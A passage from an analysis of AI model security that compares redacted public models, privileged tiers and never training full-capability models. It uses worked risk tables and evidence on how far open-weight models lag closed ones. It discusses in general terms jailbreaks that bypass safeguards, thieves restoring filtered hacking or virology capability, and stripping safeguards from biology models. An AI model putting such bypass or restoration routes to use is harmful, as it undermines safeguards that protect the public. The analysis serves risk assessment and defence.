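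O'Brien and colleagues and EleutherAI both see an opportunity in the same result. A developer could give everyone the redacted model and give only vetted users a restricted library to use with it. Vetted users would get some of the benefit of a full model even though no full model would exist. Someone who stole the weights would get only the redacted model and would have to steal or assemble the library separately. The library would be a much smaller target than a full model, but someone with a stolen account could still use it. Researchers would also have to test whether looking information up in the library works well enough for demanding tasks.

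### Hacking and other general skills

Filtering works by topic, so it is most effective when a capability depends on knowledge from one recognisable field. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing entire scientific or engineering fields can give lasting protection, but that filtering has not done this for narrower scientific topics or for general tendencies such as toxic language. They list hacking as an open question because it is closely connected with defending computers.

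Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests a serious risk that a model will learn a dangerous capability without being explicitly trained in it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws. The ability emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

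If this account is right, a developer could delete every text about hacking from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at hacking. To avoid that, the developer might have to make the model worse at programming, which few customers would accept.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post from the same month, suggests instead that Anthropic probably trained the model directly on cyberattacks using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for successes. Attacks suit this method because a program can check whether an exploit worked. If so, the developer could avoid much of the capability by leaving out this practice, without filtering any text.

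Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic and are much better placed to know how the company trained the model than the blogger, who is openly guessing. Still, "not explicitly" leaves open the possibility that the model was trained to find ordinary bugs, which is close to finding security flaws. Anthropic also didn't filter out texts on security and measure what ability remained, so the account doesn't establish how strong a filtered version would have been.

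OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss somewhat support the view that hacking depends on general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a practice system. It remained weaker than o3, even though o3 had not had this training. Showing gpt-oss examples or giving it better tools helped very little.

Some developers filter hacking material out of their training data anyway. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training data without collections of exploits, malware source code or descriptions of attackers' methods. This should make the model less useful to an unskilled criminal who wants a ready-made tool. It probably does less to stop a model that programs well from working out a new attack. A thief could also train the stolen model on public hacking puzzles, whose answers can be checked automatically. The data needed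 to restore a hacking capability may therefore cost almost nothing, whereas in biology the data makes restoration expensive.

Anthropic's test on virus shells suggests that biology has a milder form of the same problem. In the protein study, Maiwald and colleagues finetuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations, but only 33% on a second set of viruses. The same finetuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. The researchers also found that knowledge of one family of viruses helped only a little in predicting the sequences of another. A virology filter can therefore remove a good deal that general ability doesn't replace, at least in models of this size.

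## Comparing the risk of keeping and of never training

With a rough risk figure for each arrangement, a developer can work out how much security a privileged tier costs. To estimate an arrangement's risk, take every route an attacker could use, multiply its probability in a given year by the harm it would do, and add up the results:

yearly risk = sum over all routes of (probability × harm)

The share of redaction's protection that survives a privileged tier is then:

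surviving share = (risk of A − risk of B) ÷ (risk of A − risk of D)

The denominator is the security a developer gains by moving from one full model behind safeguards (A) to no full model at all (D). The numerator is the security it gains by redacting only the public model and keeping a full one for vetted users (B). A share of zero would mean that keeping a full model cancels the security benefit of redaction, and a share of 100% would mean that keeping it adds no risk. Arrangement C should score roughly the same as A if the public servers hold the removable module, and roughly the same as B if they don't.

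### Two worked cases

All the figures in these cases are invented. Harm is 100 if the full weights leak, 20 if somebody bypasses the public model's safeguards, and 5 if somebody takes over a vetted user's account. A bypass counts for more than an account takeover because a working jailbreak can spread to many people before the developer fixes it. A thief who steals redacted weights restores the removed capability in one case out of five, so the theft does 20 units of harm on average.

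In the first case, the chance that thieves obtain some weights is 4% a year under every arrangement. Under B, half of these thefts reach only the redacted model, which runs on many more machines than the full model. The yearly chance of a compromised account is 20% under A and B and zero under D, which has no privileged accounts. The chance of a public bypass is 30% under A but 3% under B and D, where an attacker would have to find something the filter missed or supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.

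| Route, first case | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of full weights | 4% × 100 = 4.0 | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 0 |
| Theft of redacted weights | 0 | 2% × 20 = 0.4 | 4% × 20 = 0.8 |
| Compromised account | 20% × 5 = 1.0 | 20% × 5 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Bypass of the public model | 30% × 20 = 6.0 | 3% × 20 = 0.6 | 3% × 20 = 0.6 |
| Total | 11.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

The surviving share is (11 − 4) ÷ (11 − 1.4), or 7 ÷ 9.6, which is 73%.

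In the second case the thief is a state service. It has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, and when it succeeds it always reaches the full model if there is one. Everything else stays the same.

| Route, second case | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of full weights | 10% × 100 = 10.0 | 10% × 100 = 10.0 | 0 |
| Theft of redacted weights | 0 | 0 | 10% × 20 = 2.0 |
| Compromised account | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
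| Bypass of the public model | 6.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 17.0 | 11.6 | 2.6 |

Now the share is (17 − 11.6) ÷ (17 − 2.6), or 5.4 ÷ 14.4, which is 38%.

A real developer faces both kinds of thief in the same year. Counting both sets of thefts gives 21 for A, 14 for B and 3.4 for D, so B provides about 40% of the protection that D does.

### Which figures matter most

Redacting the public model lowers the risk by 5.4 units a year in both cases by making a bypass less likely. In the first case it lowers the risk by another 1.6 because some thieves get the redacted model instead of the full one. The privileged tier adds 1.0 through compromised accounts in both cases, plus 1.6 through theft in the first case and 8.0 in the second. The result therefore depends mostly on how easily people can bypass a full model's safeguards and how often thieves obtain the full model.

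Changing one figure at a time in the first case shows how much each one matters.

| Change to the first case | A | B | D | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Chance of a bypass under A is 10%, not 30% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 54% |
| Every theft under B reaches the full model | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 56% |
| Only one theft in ten under B does | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 86% |
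| Chance of a compromised account is 60%, not 20% | 13.0 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 60% |
| Thieves always restore a redacted model | 11.0 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 84% |

The last row shows that the share alone can be misleading. If thieves can always restore the capability, B and D both become more dangerous, but the share rises from 73% to 84% because never training loses much of its own advantage.

The one-in-five figure is also hardest to defend when the thief is a state. Restoring a subject in a filtered model would probably cost a state very little, and it may have its own virologists to supply the data. AI may also make the work easier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove safeguards, often data filtering, from specialised biology models that anyone can download. If the state service always succeeded, the risk under D in the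 second case would be 10.6 instead of 2.6, only one unit below B. A restored model might still be less capable than one that learned the subject properly, in which case a harm of 100 would be too high. But most of D's advantage against states depends on assuming that they usually fail at fairly cheap training.

### Permanence

The formula assumes that each year's risk is independent of what happened in earlier years, which fits some routes better than others. A developer can close a stolen account or patch a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can keep fixing their models because they still control them.

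*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that published weights have "no undo button". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that stopping downloads can still slow the spread, and that a developer can make the old model obsolete by offering a safer replacement. Both measures are more useful against careless users than against someone who wanted the dangerous version. A quick response can therefore reduce the harm of a compromised account to well below 5, but it hardly changes the 100 for loose weights.

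The chance that a theft has happened also grows over time. In the first case, the full model under B has a 2% chance of being stolen each year, which adds up to 9.6% over five years. At the state service's 10% a year, the five-year chance is 41%.

Deleting the full model stops the risk of theft from accumulating. In the second case, a developer that deletes it after one year faces a 10% chance of a theft instead of 41%. Deletion does not remove stolen copies, so a time limit is most useful if the developer sets it before training the model. Deleting a model in its fifth year, after a security scare, removes only the risk of later thefts.

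### How far behind open-weight models are

Both tables also assume that an attacker can't get the capability elsewhere. Other companies publish the weights of strong models, and in 2026 the best of these open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' general ability on a common index. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched the score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had estimated the average gap since January at four months, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) had estimated that one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

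The most careful measurements are of hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the strongest open model of June, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

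| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best models since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
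| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private test. The shortest estimates of the lag are therefore probably a little too short.

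Open models are also weaker at long attacks than at single steps. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, although it often got through the early stages. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed all 32 in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

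The same assessment shows how far ahead a closed model can be after a sudden improvement. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser, the strongest models built exploits that could run arbitrary code for an average of 20, while Kimi K3 built no such exploits. AISI likewise cautions that its estimate of four to seven months may not apply to the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

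The evidence is thinner for biology. In April, an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52% on a practical virology exam given by SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. That was higher than any human expert who had taken the exam. According to The Next Web, the safety group SaferAI later found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology, and that it refused none of the tasks. If SaferAI is right, an open model with expert-level answers in practical virology already exists or soon will. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct.

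GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but this matters little here because anyone who runs the weights can remove that behaviour.

Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back its weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners had privileged access to test the model during that time, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. After that, criminals could download a model with that level of hacking ability, even if other developers withheld theirs.

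### How the lag shortens the protection

Suppose a rival publishes an equally dangerous model *L* months after a developer finishes its full model. Once the rival's model is out, stealing the developer's model gives criminals little they couldn't download. Never training the model therefore protects people for roughly *L* months.

In the first case, B is riskier than D by 2.6 units a year. The difference shrinks to 0.9 if only the first four months count, and to 1.5 if the first seven do. In the second case, the difference is 9.0 for the full year, 3.0 for four months and 5.3 for seven.

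Even these figures may be too high, because someone who steals the model three months into a four-month lag gets only a month's head start. If harm is proportional to the head start, it grows with the square of the lag, since a longer lag allows more thefts and makes each more valuable. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven in 2026. Between the midpoints of those ranges, the lag shrank from 8 months to 5.5, so the advantage of never training fell by about half.

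One weakness of the calculation is that an attacker may need only a few weeks with a model to find a serious flaw or plan an experiment, in which case a longer head start is no more useful.

The model also needs protection from the moment training ends, which may be months before the release. Raschka points out that companies may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a full model internally for three months before launch, and an open equivalent appears four months after launch, thieves have seven months to steal a model when they can't download an equivalent.

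Rival models weaken the case for redaction as well as the case for never training. Once anyone can download a model that is good at virology, redacting a public model no longer keeps that ability from anyone. In the worked cases, the differences between A, B and D all shrink by the same proportion, so the surviving share is still 73% or 38%, but of a much smaller total. A developer that cites open models to defend its privileged tier therefore has to explain why it still redacts its public model.

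The lag may partly depend on what the leading developers offer. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 may be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, didn't respond to a request for comment. If rivals' models do gain dangerous skills through distillation, keeping full models from the public might also lengthen the lag.

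### The case for keeping a full model

The best security argument for keeping a full model is that the capability will spread anyway, and defenders should get it first. AISI calls the lag between closed and open models a "preparation time", when people with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. If no developer trained a full model until an open one appeared, defenders would have no such time. A single developer can't prevent the open one from appearing because, as Özcan and colleagues note, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

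Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, it turned the fixes into working exploits, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A security team that finds such flaws months earlier, with a stronger model, can deliver the fixes before a criminal has a model like GLM-5.3.

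The tier improves security overall if vetted users prevent more than 2.6 units of harm a year in the first worked case, or 9.0 in the second. For hacking, that seems quite achievable with a small tier, because repairing one flaw in a popular browser protects hundreds of millions of people.

Abstaining alone can also leave most of the risk in place. Suppose three other companies each have a 4% yearly chance of losing an equally capable full model. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is 11.5%. If a fourth developer keeps its own full model under arrangement B, with a 2% yearly chance of losing it, the combined risk rises to 13.3%.

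### The case for never training one

The case for never training, however, rests on a loss that nobody can reverse. A state service may well be able to steal the full model, since the leading developers are reportedly at or just below SL3. If the service, or someone who steals the weights from it, then publishes them, the lag immediately drops to zero, so defenders lose their time to prepare and everyone else loses protection.

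A developer can also reverse a decision not to train a full-capability model, but it can't reverse the theft of one. It can train the model a year later, when its security may be better and open models may already have the same capabilities.

The lag limits the danger less than the four-month calculation implies, because that calculation covers only one model. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, 5.1 by early September and 5.2 in November. A company working at that pace almost always has a full-capability model worth stealing because it is ahead of anything people can download. Never training such models therefore provides continuous protection, although each model accounts for only a few months of it.

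Preparation time is also worth less if defenders are slow. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos observes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Defenders are slower still in biology. Vetted researchers could use a full model to work on vaccines, or to check whether DNA suppliers would notice a disguised order, but a lag of four to seven months leaves little time to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. The 2.6 or 9.0 units that the tier has to make up are much harder to gain in virology than in computer security, and a stolen virology model could do harm for as long as somebody kept a copy.
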